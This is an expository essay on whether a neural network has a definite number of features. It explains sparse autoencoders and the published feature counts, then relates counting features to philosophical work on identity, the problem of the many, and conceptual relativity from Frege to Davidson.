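# Does a neural network have a fixed number of features? Counting, individuation and privileged frameworks in interpretability

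## What features are and how researchers arrive at a number

In research on artificial neural networks, a feature is a part or pattern of a network's internal activity that stands for something, such as the colour red, Hebrew text or the Golden Gate Bridge. Features are the usual building blocks of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers in the field often report how many features they have found. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, announced in 2023 that its researchers had split one layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In 2024 a team at the company published a set of 34 million. The extent to which these figures are true counts depends on what features are and on how the researchers looked for them.

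### Activation vectors and directions

A neural network computes in layers. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In a layer of 512 neurons, this vector has 512 entries, one per neuron, and we can picture it as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a fixed proportion among the entries. For example, moving along one direction might raise one neuron's activation, raise a second's by half as much, and lower a third's.

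The 512 neurons in this layer can't simply be counted as 512 features, because neurons rarely stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In some places, such as the residual stream of a transformer (the design behind current language models), the individual entries have no special status. The residual stream is a running sum to which every component adds its output, and no operation there singles out one axis over another. One could rotate the axes and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing what the network computes.

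Researchers therefore moved from neurons to directions. The linear representation hypothesis says that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". On this hypothesis an activation vector $x$ is approximately a weighted sum,

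$$x \approx \sum_i \alpha_i d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the strength with which that feature is present.

Researchers don't yet know how much of a network fits this picture. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, on which all concepts are best represented linearly, from a weak version, on which some are. The weak version has good support, since simple linear classifiers can identify many concepts from activation vectors, and adding a single direction to a vector can change what a model writes in the expected way. The strong version faces a fair number of counterexamples, and the survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) add that whether a representation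 is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, which matters for counting them.

### Superposition

A 512-dimensional space can contain at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, so if features had to be at right angles, a layer could have no more features than dimensions. Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. This causes interference, in which an active feature makes others that overlap with it look slightly active too. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

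Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in a very small network. They made up artificial inputs in which each number was, by stipulation, one feature, equal to zero with some chosen probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the input $x$ into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature also had an importance, which set how much an error on it cost. With five features, two dimensions and features that were active all the time, the trained network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the researchers made the features sparse, the network stored additional ones at overlapping angles.

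In this experiment, researchers can count the represented features. Each feature has its own column in $W$, and the length of that column shows whether the network represents it. The count works because the researchers wrote the list of features themselves, whereas nobody has such a list for a language model.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. It should produce polysemantic neurons, but these can also arise when a network has no more features than neurons. Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only a lower bound on the number of features, which is that they outnumber the dimensions.

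### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most researchers have used some form of sparse autoencoder, or SAE, to get from activation vectors to a list of directions. An SAE is a small, separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector of the network under study by combining a few items from a large dictionary. The idea comes from sparse coding, which neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers developed in the 1990s. Many papers call the dictionary's items "features", but "latents" is more cautious, because an item may not correspond to anything the network under study uses.

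The version in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, shows the parts clearly. An encoder takes an activation vector $x$ with $D$ entries and computes an activity for each of $F$ latents:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_{i}\cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right), \qquad i = 1,\dots,F.$$

The encoder thus compares $x$ with a learned pattern for latent $i$, adds an offset, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. A decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents, each in proportion to its activity:

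$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of the decoder's weight matrix. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\; \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2 \;\right].$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents and so favours solutions in which few are active. (The length $\|d_i\|_2$ is there to close a loophole. Without it, training could shrink every activity and lengthen every direction to compensate, which would lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction as it was.)

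When $F$ is larger than $D$, infinitely many combinations of latents add up to the same vector, and reconstruction alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. The sparsity penalty favors combinations with fewer active latents, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error one accepts in return. Templeton and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5 and admitted that they did not know how to tell whether this was a good balance.

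The dictionary size $F$ fixes the shape of both weight matrices, so the researcher has to choose it before training starts. Training changes only the values in the matrices, so it can leave some latents unused but cannot add new ones.

### Where the published numbers come from

The figure of "more than 4,000" comes from an October 2023 paper by Bricken and colleagues, who trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They tried dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072 and analysed one run in detail. That run had 4,096 latents because the researchers chose a dictionary eight times the number of neurons. Of these latents, 168 never fired on any of 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. The researchers excluded both groups from further analysis, which left 3,636. If they had focused on the largest run instead,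 their headline figure for the same 512 neurons could have been 131,000.

Larger dictionaries capture more of a layer's contribution to the model's predictions. Replacing the layer's real activations with the SAE's output preserved 79% of that contribution in the run with 4,096 latents and 94.5% in a run with 131,072. Larger dictionaries also often have several narrow latents where a small one has a single broad latent, which researchers call feature splitting. In its summary of the work, Anthropic compares the number of features to a "knob" that sets the resolution at which one views the model.

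In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at the middle layer and counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on any token in a sample of 10 million.

| Dictionary size | Share dead | Live latents, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
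| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The dictionary sizes are powers of two, a common choice in computing. The figure of 34 million is the last of these sizes, rounded, and almost two thirds of those latents were inactive on the test sample.

The number of live latents depends on a cut-off that the researcher chooses. The 2023 work tested for dead latents on 100 million examples, and the 2024 work on 10 million tokens. Barez and colleagues give a firing rate below 0.01% as an example of a threshold for calling a latent dead, and add that the threshold should vary with the setting. Applied to the largest dictionary, that threshold would reduce the count of live latents from 12 million to at most 3 million. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, so the firing rates of all the latents add up to less than 300, and at most 3 million of them can fire on 0.01% of tokens or more.

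Templeton and colleagues did not present 34 million as the number of features in the model, and they thought it likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all. The model could list all the boroughs of London, yet they found latents for only about 60% of them. They also estimated that a dictionary would need something like a billion live latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Over the range they tested, the dictionary size that gave the lowest loss for a given amount of computing kept growing with the amount of computing, so the tests did not point to a natural maximum size. They had no estimate of the total number of features and wondered whether a total was "even the right frame".

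The techniques behind both results are now dated. In 2026 the SAE with the penalty shown above serves mainly as a baseline, because the penalty also reduces the activity of latents that should be strongly active. Top-k SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ most active latents for each vector. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent, below which its activity counts as zero. Transcoders predict a component's output from its input, so their latents describe a step of computation rather than a single state. In all these methods, the researcher still chooses the dictionary size, normally as a whole-number multiple of the layer's dimension. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists multiples between 2 and 16 as typical for the residual stream, depending on the depth of the layer. It also recommends presenting what an SAE finds as "one valid approximate decomposition rather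 than the true features".

### Latents, vehicles and contents

The word "feature" is also ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use it for a component inside the model and sometimes for a property of the input. The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* documents papers that use it both ways, including one by Elhage and colleagues in which a feature is a dog's snout in one place and a direction in activation space in another. Philosophers of mind commonly distinguish between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, and its content, which is what that state represents.

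The best-known latent from Claude 3 Sonnet activates most strongly on text that almost always refers to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers trained the dictionary only on text. Suppose that this latent corresponds to something the network uses. Then the vehicle is activity along a direction in the middle layer, and the content is the bridge itself. There is no reason why the number of vehicles should match the number of contents. The network might represent the bridge along one direction in the middle layer and along others elsewhere, which would make several vehicles with one content. It might also represent something that has no vehicle of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that a latent for "large non-capital city" and one for "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. It is not obvious whether a network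 that worked this way would represent two contents or three.

So the question "how many features does this network have?" can ask for three different numbers:

- the number of latents in a dictionary that someone trained on the network;
- the number of vehicles in the network;
- the number of contents that the network represents.

The number of latents is easy to look up because researchers set it, but it doesn't directly indicate the number of vehicles or contents. A dictionary may contain latents that match nothing in the network and may miss vehicles that exist, so its size is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of vehicles. The London boroughs example shows the same problem for contents, since a model can evidently have information about a place for which no latent was found.

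Researchers disagree about whether there is a true number of features behind the dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features, which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could be of any size, but they allowed that on some theories of superposition the search for the correct number "may not be well-posed". Williams and colleagues go further and challenge the assumption that a network has one natural decomposition independent of what the researcher wants to explain. The dispute is about whether the network alone fixes any of these numbers or whether each depends on how one decides what counts as one feature.

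## Criteria of identity: what must be settled before features can be counted

### A number belongs to a concept

The German logician Gottlob Frege gave the classic account of what counting requires in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). He imagined handing someone a pile of playing cards and asking for the number of "these". The request is incomplete because the pile may be both one pack and 52 cards, and the person has to know which to count. Weight is different, since the pile weighs the same whatever we call it. Frege concluded that a number belongs to a concept, such as "card in this pile", and not to the pile itself. Zero gave him a further argument. When we say "Venus has no moons", we can't be describing the moons of Venus, because there are none, but we can be saying that nothing falls under the concept "moon of Venus".

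This doesn't make numbers arbitrary. Once we have chosen the concept "card in this pile", the answer 52 is a fact about the pile, and someone who gets 51 has made a mistake.

Modern logic shows what a count depends on. "There are exactly two Fs" becomes

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\bigl[\,Fx \wedge Fy \wedge x\neq y \wedge \forall z\,(Fz \rightarrow z=x \vee z=y)\,\bigr].$$

In words, there are an $x$ and a $y$ that are both F and are not identical, and anything that is F is identical with one of them. The formula uses both the concept F and the identity sign, so to count features we have to know which things are features and when $a$ is the same feature as $b$. A rule for when $a$ is the same feature as $b$ is a criterion of identity.

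Philosophers call a term a sortal if it supplies what we need to count the things it applies to. "Card" and "pack" are sortals, but "red thing" arguably isn't. Half of a red card is also a red thing, and so is half of that half. Frege noted that no finite number belongs to a concept like "red", because we can divide a red thing in many ways into parts that are still red.

### Geach and relative identity

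The British philosopher Peter Geach thought Frege should have gone further. In *Relative Identity and Number*, Perry quotes Geach's view that it "makes no sense" to judge whether $x$ and $y$ are the same unless we state or imply a general term, as in "the same F".

Frege's thesis that we can't count until we have said what kind of thing we are counting is easily confused with a stronger one, that identity itself is relative to a kind, so that $x$ and $y$ can be the same F but different Gs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) gives the example of a sculptor who makes a statue on Monday, squashes it, and makes a new statue from the same clay on Tuesday. On the stronger thesis, Monday's object and Tuesday's object are the same piece of clay but different statues. Some philosophers accept such cases and also keep ordinary, absolute identity, while Geach held that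 there is no absolute identity.

The standard objection rests on Leibniz's Law, the principle that if $x$ and $y$ are identical, whatever is true of $x$ is true of $y$. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ are the same F but different Gs. Since $x$ is the same G as $x$, if being the same F is a form of identity, Leibniz's Law implies that $y$ is also the same G as $x$, which contradicts the supposition.

Defenders of relative identity reply that things that are "the same F" need share only some properties, as with congruence in mathematics. Two whole numbers are congruent modulo 3 if their difference is a multiple of 3, so 2 and 11 are congruent. Replacing one with the other in a sum or product gives a congruent result, even though 2 is even and 11 is odd. But such relations look more like similarity than identity, and defenders have said little about which properties each "same F" must preserve. Molto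 (2014), in *The Strong Theory of Relative Identity*, finds the arguments for Geach's theory inconclusive and the arguments against it unsuccessful. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the denial of absolute identity as false if taken literally.

Counting features does not require the strong thesis. A researcher who says that two latents from different dictionaries are "the same feature" means that these two distinct items belong together. The standard way for logicians to handle this is to count groups instead of items. For example, if we want to ignore differences between people with the same income, we can count income groups instead of people, and the groups are identical or distinct in the ordinary, absolute sense. We could likewise sort latents into groups and call each group a feature. But this works only if the sorting relation is an equivalence relation. In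 particular, it must be transitive, meaning that if $a$ goes with $b$ and $b$ goes with $c$, then $a$ goes with $c$.

### The problem of the many

Counting can be difficult even with a familiar sortal such as "cat". In 1980 Geach and the American philosopher Peter Unger separately published versions of what is now called the problem of the many. In Geach's version, a cat called Tibbles is sitting on a mat. *Many, but almost one*, a summary of a paper by the philosopher David Lewis, follows a telling in which Tibbles has 1,000 hairs. For each hair, there is an object made up of all of Tibbles except that hair. If the hair fell out, what remained would certainly be a cat, so it's hard to see why it isn't a cat already. There are then 1,001 candidates on the mat, where we would count one cat. Clouds raise the same problem, because their droplets thin out gradually and millions of slightly different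 collections of droplets are equally good candidates for being the cloud.

Unger concluded that, strictly speaking, there are no clouds. Others have accepted that there are millions. Geach answered that the 1,001 candidates are different lumps of matter but the same cat. This answer relies on the strong thesis and is open to the objection from Leibniz's Law, since one candidate includes a hair that another lacks.

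López de Sa (2014) explains in *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* that Lewis had two answers, which he considered complementary. One is that only one candidate is a cat, though it is indeterminate which. The other is that all of them are cats, but they are almost identical, and in everyday life we count by almost-identity. "There is one cat on the mat" then means that there is a cat on the mat and all cats on the mat are almost identical with it. Lewis pointed out that we often count by something looser than identity. For example, someone who has difficulty walking and wants to know how many roads lie ahead will count two roads as one if they have merged where the person will cross.

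The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* discusses two objections to counting almost identical candidates as one. The first is that we also know how to count by strict identity, and when we do, there still seems to be one cat. The second is that similar puzzles arise where the candidates are not almost identical. If it's unclear whether an attached garage is part of Fred's house, then the building with the garage and the building without it are both candidates. They may differ a lot in size, yet Fred has one house.

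A related proposal deals with the garage by counting things that don't overlap. On this reading, "there is exactly one F" means that there is an F and no F is wholly distinct from it. Lewis applied this idea to a square with both diagonals drawn in, which contains eight triangles, four small and four large. Someone who counts only four may mean that there are four triangles that don't overlap one another, and that every triangle overlaps at least one of those four. The entry's counterexample is that we say there are three ways to get to the office even if all three begin with the same driveway.

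Lewis's square also shows that this way of counting needn't give a single answer, which is a deeper problem. The two large triangles on either side of one diagonal don't overlap, and every triangle in the figure overlaps at least one of them, so by the same reasoning there are exactly two triangles. One large triangle and the two small ones opposite it give exactly three.

### Two and a half oranges

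Some counts don't seem to be whole numbers. In *Wholes, Parts, and Numbers*, Salmon (1997) describes a table with three oranges on it. He cuts one in half and eats one of the halves. The obvious count is now two and a half. But the remaining half either is an orange, in which case there are three on the table, or isn't, in which case there are two.

Salmon came across the puzzle when a student in his logic class asked why "at least two but not at least three" has to mean exactly two, when it could mean two and a half. It must mean exactly two on the logical definition above, because a thing either falls under the concept or doesn't. One possible solution is to say that the question is about the amount of orange-stuff. But two pumpkins still count as two if one weighs a few ounces and the other 600 pounds, and people still answer "two and a half" when told that the question is how many and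 not how much. Another is to read the answer as "two oranges and one orange-half". Salmon objects that this includes the claim that there are exactly two oranges, which someone who answers "two and a half" would reject.

*Counting, measuring, and the fractional cardinalities puzzle* explains why the usual theory of counting gives only whole numbers. An orange can serve as a unit because it has no smaller oranges as parts. It isn't obvious that features meet this condition, since one feature might have others as parts. Some researchers also calculate "effective" numbers of features, which can be fractions. These may be good measurements, but they are not counts in Frege's sense.

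### Candidate definitions of "feature"

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and were not fully satisfied with any. All three concern properties of the input, so they define contents in the sense of the previous section.

On the broadest definition, a feature is any function of the input. This gives a precise criterion of identity, since two functions are the same if they have the same value for every input. But it allows far too many features. If an input has just ten yes-or-no entries, there are 1,024 possible inputs and $2^{1024}$ yes-or-no functions of them, a number with 309 digits. Elhage and colleagues also objected that some functions seem more basic than others. "Cat" and "car" look like two features, whereas "cat + car" and "cat − car" look like mixtures. Each pair can be calculated from the other, so even if we knew there were exactly two features here,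 we would not know which two.

Elhage and colleagues next consider defining a feature as a property that humans can understand. This shortens the list but gives up the precise criterion of identity. Having equal sides and having equal angles are the same function of a triangle, since every triangle with one has the other, but they are arguably two concepts, because a person can grasp one without the other. Their own objection is that the definition leaves out features we don't yet understand. If AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, relies on some chemical structure unknown to science, that should surely count as a feature. We could include everything humans might come to understand, but then we couldn't list what to count.

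Elhage and colleagues tentatively settled on defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. By this test, "cat" and "car" are two features if large networks reliably have one neuron for cats and another for cars. Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is "slightly circular", presumably because a network is sufficiently large only if it has room to give each feature its own neuron. The definition also makes the number of features in one network depend on larger networks, most of which don't exist. Suppose that networks of a certain size have a neuron for dogs, and that still larger ones have a neuron for each breed and none for dogs in general. Whether "dog" is a feature then depends on which networks we look at. Since each feature only has to get its neuron at some size, there may also be no size at which every feature has one.

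Researchers also use the word "feature" for parts of the network, that is, for vehicles. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four such uses: neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements (latents, in an SAE) and components of circuits.

If features are neurons, they are easy to count, since each neuron has its own place in the layer. But then "feature" is just another word for "neuron", and the count includes the polysemantic neurons that led researchers to look for features elsewhere.

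A linear direction counts as a feature if the activity along it varies systematically with some property of interest. The criterion of identity for directions is precise, since two arrows have the same direction if one is a positive multiple of the other, but the problem of the many still returns. If a direction tracks whether a text is positive or negative in tone, activity along a direction tilted one degree from it will normally track tone almost as well, and there are infinitely many such tilts. Yet we want to say that there is one direction for tone, just as there is one cat on the mat. Joshi and colleagues also describe larger disagreements, in which classifiers trained on different datasets may yield different directions for the same concept, each capturing part of a representation that takes up several dimensions.

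Joshi and colleagues define a feature, for their own purposes, as a subspace, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin of activation space. Subspaces have a clear criterion of identity, since two are the same if they contain the same vectors. But a plane contains infinitely many lines through the origin, each of which is also a subspace, so "subspace", like "red thing", gives no finite count. Joshi and colleagues don't use the definition to count features, and they leave it to further evidence whether a given subspace means anything, so this is not a defect in their paper.

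Within one dictionary, each latent has its own place in the list, and the researcher chooses the total. But we can't tell from their positions whether latent 700 in one dictionary and latent 12,000 in another are the same feature. We need a further criterion to decide that.

A circuit is a part of a network that contributes causally to some behaviour, and here the number of features depends on how one totals them across behaviours. A component that belongs to the circuits for two behaviours is one component but has two circuit memberships, just as an airline counts one person who takes two flights as two passengers. Joshi and colleagues add that a behaviour seldom has a unique circuit, since other circuits can often produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

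These choices affect whether the superposition hypothesis is true, as well as the final count. Barez and colleagues state the hypothesis as $m \gg d$, where $m$ is the number of features and $d$ the number of dimensions. If features are neurons, $m$ equals $d$ in a layer of neurons and the hypothesis is false by definition. If features are subspaces, $m$ is infinite and the hypothesis is trivially true. If features are latents, anyone can make it true by training a large enough dictionary. The hypothesis is a claim about the network only if our criterion for features doesn't settle its truth in advance.

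### Similarity as a criterion

A natural response to the tilted directions is to count two directions as one feature if they are close enough. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Researchers use cosine similarity thresholds when they match latents between dictionaries.

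Take three directions in a plane, at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, and a threshold of 0.7. The similarity between 0 and 40 degrees is 0.77, and so is that between 40 and 80. Between 0 and 80 degrees it is only 0.17. So the first direction matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first does not match the third. The relation isn't transitive, which means that it doesn't sort the directions into groups. We have to add a rule for merging them, and the number of features depends on the rule:

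| Merging rule | Resulting groups | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Merge directions linked by a chain of matches | 0, 40 and 80 together | 1 |
| Form as few groups as possible in which every pair matches | 0 and 40, with 80 alone; or 0 alone, with 40 and 80 | 2 |
| Merge directions that match exactly the same directions | 0, 40 and 80 all separate | 3 |

Each rule has a drawback. The chain rule can merge unrelated directions. With directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, neighbouring directions have a similarity of 0.71, so the rule merges two directions at right angles. If every pair in a group has to match, we get a definite number but no reason to put the middle direction in one group rather than the other. The rule that keeps the directions at 0, 40 and 80 degrees apart makes the identity of two directions depend on what else is on the list. If we had not found the direction at 80 degrees, those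 at 0 and 40 would match the same directions and count as one feature.

Lewis's method doesn't settle the count either. Every direction matches the one at 40 degrees, so by almost-identity there is exactly one feature. But the directions at 0 and 80 degrees don't match each other, and every direction matches at least one of them. So if we count features that don't match each other, as Lewis counted triangles that don't overlap, there are exactly two.

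A higher threshold would separate these three directions, but the same problem arises at any threshold below 1 for some directions with smaller angles between them. A threshold of exactly 1 makes the relation transitive, but then directions that differ even slightly count as different features.

A count based on similarity need not be arbitrary. Suppose there are four directions, at 0, 5, 90 and 95 degrees. The similarity within each close pair is above 0.99, and no other similarity is above 0.09. Any threshold from 0.1 to 0.99 gives two features under all three merging rules, as does Lewis's method. We can count these directions, like cats on separate mats, because the candidates come in tight bunches with wide gaps between them. Researchers have to examine a real network to find out whether its directions do the same.

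## Conceptual relativity and the idea of a privileged framework

If a network's directions don't form tight clusters, different merging rules give different numbers of features, and we need to know whether one of the rules is right. Since the mid-twentieth century, philosophers have argued about the more general question of whether two descriptions of the world can disagree about how many things there are and both be correct. Rudolf Carnap, W. V. Quine, Hilary Putnam and Eli Hirsch all said yes, or something close to it, but for different reasons. David Lewis and Theodore Sider are the best-known defenders of the opposing view, that some ways of dividing up the world are objectively better than others.

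### Carnap's internal and external questions

In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, Carnap (1950) says that when people begin to talk about a new kind of thing, they introduce new expressions and rules for using them. He calls such a system a linguistic framework. The framework for natural numbers has numerals such as "five", the general term "number", words such as "prime" and "greater than", and variables that let us say "there is a number such that ...".

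Carnap calls a question internal if it is asked within a framework. "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" is internal to the everyday framework of things, and we answer it by looking. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is internal to the framework of numbers, and we answer it by proof. An external question asks whether the entities in a framework, taken as a whole, are real. Suppose one philosopher says that numbers really exist and another denies it. Carnap could not think of any evidence that both would accept as relevant, so he treated their dispute as a pseudo-question until they could agree on what would count as evidence.

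The remaining question, whether to use the framework, is practical, and its answer is a matter of degree. Facts bear on it. Every measurement in physics gives a rational number (a fraction), yet physicists use real numbers as coordinates, because otherwise the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 would have no length. Everyday observation strongly supports using three dimensions for space but doesn't force us to. If balls really did move out of sealed boxes at séances, using four might be advisable. But Carnap treated a framework's efficiency only as a reason to use it, not as evidence that the things in it are real.

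Scholars disagree about how large a framework is. *Carnapian frameworks* (Broughton, 2021) discusses an influential reading by Matti Eklund, on which a framework is a natural language, such as English, and an internal question is any question asked in that language. For features we need a smaller framework, consisting of a choice of basic terms, kinds and criteria of identity. "How many of this dictionary's 4,096 latents fired on the test sample?" is then an internal question with a definite answer. "Are the latents the real features?" looks external, unless someone can say what would count as evidence either way.

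### Quine's ontological relativity

Quine rejected this division. Carnap reports that Quine saw no sharp boundary between accepting a language and accepting an assertion made in it. On Quine's view, we adopt a framework as part of adopting a theory, and evidence bears on both together. In practice, though, both men advised tolerance and experimentation.

Quine's own form of relativity is about what words refer to. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so the linguist can't tell by pointing which of these the word refers to. The linguist could point to an ear and then to a foot and ask whether they are the same gavagai, but would first have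 to translate the local word for "same", which might mean "belongs to the same animal as". Quine argued that a linguist could always save an odd translation of "gavagai" by adjusting the translations of "same", "one", "two" and the plural.

In his essay *Ontological Relativity* (1968), Quine added a more general argument using proxy functions. A proxy function $f$ pairs each object with another object, one to one. We might pair every physical object with the region of space and time that it occupies. We then reinterpret each predicate $P$ as a new predicate $P^*$, so that

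$$P^*(f(x)) \text{ is true exactly when } P(x) \text{ is true.}$$

"The rabbit is white" now means that a certain region is occupied by something white. If we reinterpret every predicate in this way, all the sentences of the theory keep their truth values, although they are about different things. Quine concluded that we can say what a theory is about only relative to an interpretation of it in some other language that we take for granted.

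These two examples affect counting differently. A proxy function is one to one, so it leaves the number of objects unchanged. Rabbits and rabbit parts don't match up one to one, so choosing between them changes the number. The same contrast exists in networks. Rotating the axes of the residual stream, with matching changes to the weights, is like applying a proxy function, because it replaces every direction with another without merging or splitting any. The freedom to rotate is a good reason to doubt that the individual axes mean anything, but no reason to doubt that there is a definite number of features.

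### Putnam's world of three individuals

In *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987), Putnam described a tiny world with three individuals, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. Most people would say that it contains three objects. Some Polish logicians, however, worked with mereology, a theory of parts and wholes in which any objects have a sum that is itself an object. They would count seven:

$$x_1,\; x_2,\; x_3,\; x_1+x_2,\; x_1+x_3,\; x_2+x_3,\; x_1+x_2+x_3.$$

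If every sum of individuals counts as an object, a world of $n$ individuals with no parts in common contains $2^n-1$ objects, so a world of ten contains 1,023.

Putnam held that neither answer is mistaken, and that it's pointless to ask how many objects there really are. In a passage that Rossberg (2008) quotes, Putnam writes that we use words such as "object" and "exist" in many ways, none of which gives their one true meaning. This goes further than Frege's point about cards and packs. "Card" and "pack" are different terms, and the same person can count by both, whereas the two sides here both use "object" and intend it to cover everything there is. Putnam also thought that there can be several equally good descriptions even when we have settled what we are interested in. He used the example against metaphysical realism, which he understood as the view that the world consists of one fixed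 totality of objects.

Raatikainen (2001), in *Putnam, languages and worlds*, objects that this reasoning confuses languages with theories. We can develop the objection as a dilemma. If the two logicians speak different languages, "three" and "seven" conflict no more than 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit do, and we have no reason to give up a single totality of objects. If they speak the same language, they hold incompatible theories, and at least one of them is wrong. Hirsch takes the first option and argues that it's more interesting than it sounds.

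### Hirsch's quantifier variance

A quantifier is an expression such as "there is" or "everything". Quantifier variance is the thesis that "there is" can have different meanings in different possible languages, and that some of these languages are equally good for describing reality. In *Quantifier Variance*, Hirsch and Warren first assume that what a community's words mean depends on how people use them, and that we should interpret people charitably, so that what they say after reflection mostly comes out true. They then define a quantifier by its role in inference. For example, "there is" counts as one partly because we can infer "there is an F" from "$a$ is F". Communities could share this pattern of inference and still differ widely in which existence sentences they accept. Hirsch and Warren conclude that there are many possible languages whose quantifiers differ in meaning, a claim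 they call modest variance. They say that Sider, who opposes quantifier variance, accepts this claim.

Strong variance adds that when two such languages are equivalent, neither is closer to reality. Two languages are equivalent if, for every sentence of one, the other has a sentence that is true in exactly the same possible circumstances. The languages of Putnam's two logicians are equivalent in this sense, at least for sentences about how many objects there are. "There are exactly seven objects" in the language that counts every sum is true in the same circumstances as "there are exactly three objects" in the other. "There are exactly five objects" is never true in the language with sums, because no whole number $n$ makes $2^n-1$ equal to 5, so it corresponds to a contradiction in the other language.

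According to Rossberg, this view is attractive because it lets someone accept that conceptual schemes are relative and still be a realist, since the world makes each existence statement true or false once its meaning is settled. Hirsch and Warren insist on the same point. People invented the concept of a planet, but it doesn't follow that they invented planets. Hirsch and Warren also deny that every dispute nobody can settle is empty. Some disputes about the past may be impossible to settle but still concern real facts, because the two sides' statements would be true in different circumstances.

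The condition of equivalence matters for features because, as Bricken and colleagues found, larger dictionaries preserve more of a layer's contribution to the model's predictions than smaller ones do. Two dictionaries that lose different amounts of information don't describe the layer equally well, so strong variance doesn't imply that they are on a par. To show that the choice between two frameworks for features is arbitrary in Hirsch's sense, one would have to show that they can express the same facts about the network.

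### How the four theses differ

| | What is relative | Relative to what | Effect on counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnap | Which kinds of things we speak of | A framework that we choose because it is useful | Each framework has its own internal questions of number |
| Quine | What the words of a theory refer to | A translation into another language | Proxy functions leave counts alone, but other translations can change them |
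| Putnam | What counts as an object | A conceptual scheme | The same world has three objects or seven |
| Hirsch | What "there is" means | A language | The number we state changes, but the fact that we express with it may not |

The theses also differ in how much realism they allow. Carnap thought that neither realists nor their opponents were asserting anything. Quine thought that we learn what exists from our best theory, but that it makes no sense to ask what the theory's words refer to except relative to a translation. Putnam gave up the idea of a single totality of objects. Hirsch thinks that most of what exists is wholly independent of language and that our choices affect only what we mean by "exists".

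Hirsch's version is the hardest to dismiss when applied to features, because it doesn't require doubting that the network is real. Someone can accept every weight and activation as a plain fact and still think that "feature" has several equally good meanings.

### Davidson's attack on conceptual schemes

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that talk of different conceptual schemes makes no sense. He identified schemes with languages and proposed that two people have different schemes only if they cannot translate each other's languages. He thought we could never have grounds for believing that someone's scheme differs from ours. If we could translate nothing that some creatures utter, we would have no reason to think they were speaking a language at all, let alone saying anything true. If we could translate most of what they say, we would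 have had to assume that they are right about most things by our standards. When a sentence still resisted translation, we could explain this by a difference in either concepts or beliefs, and we would have no evidence to decide between the two.

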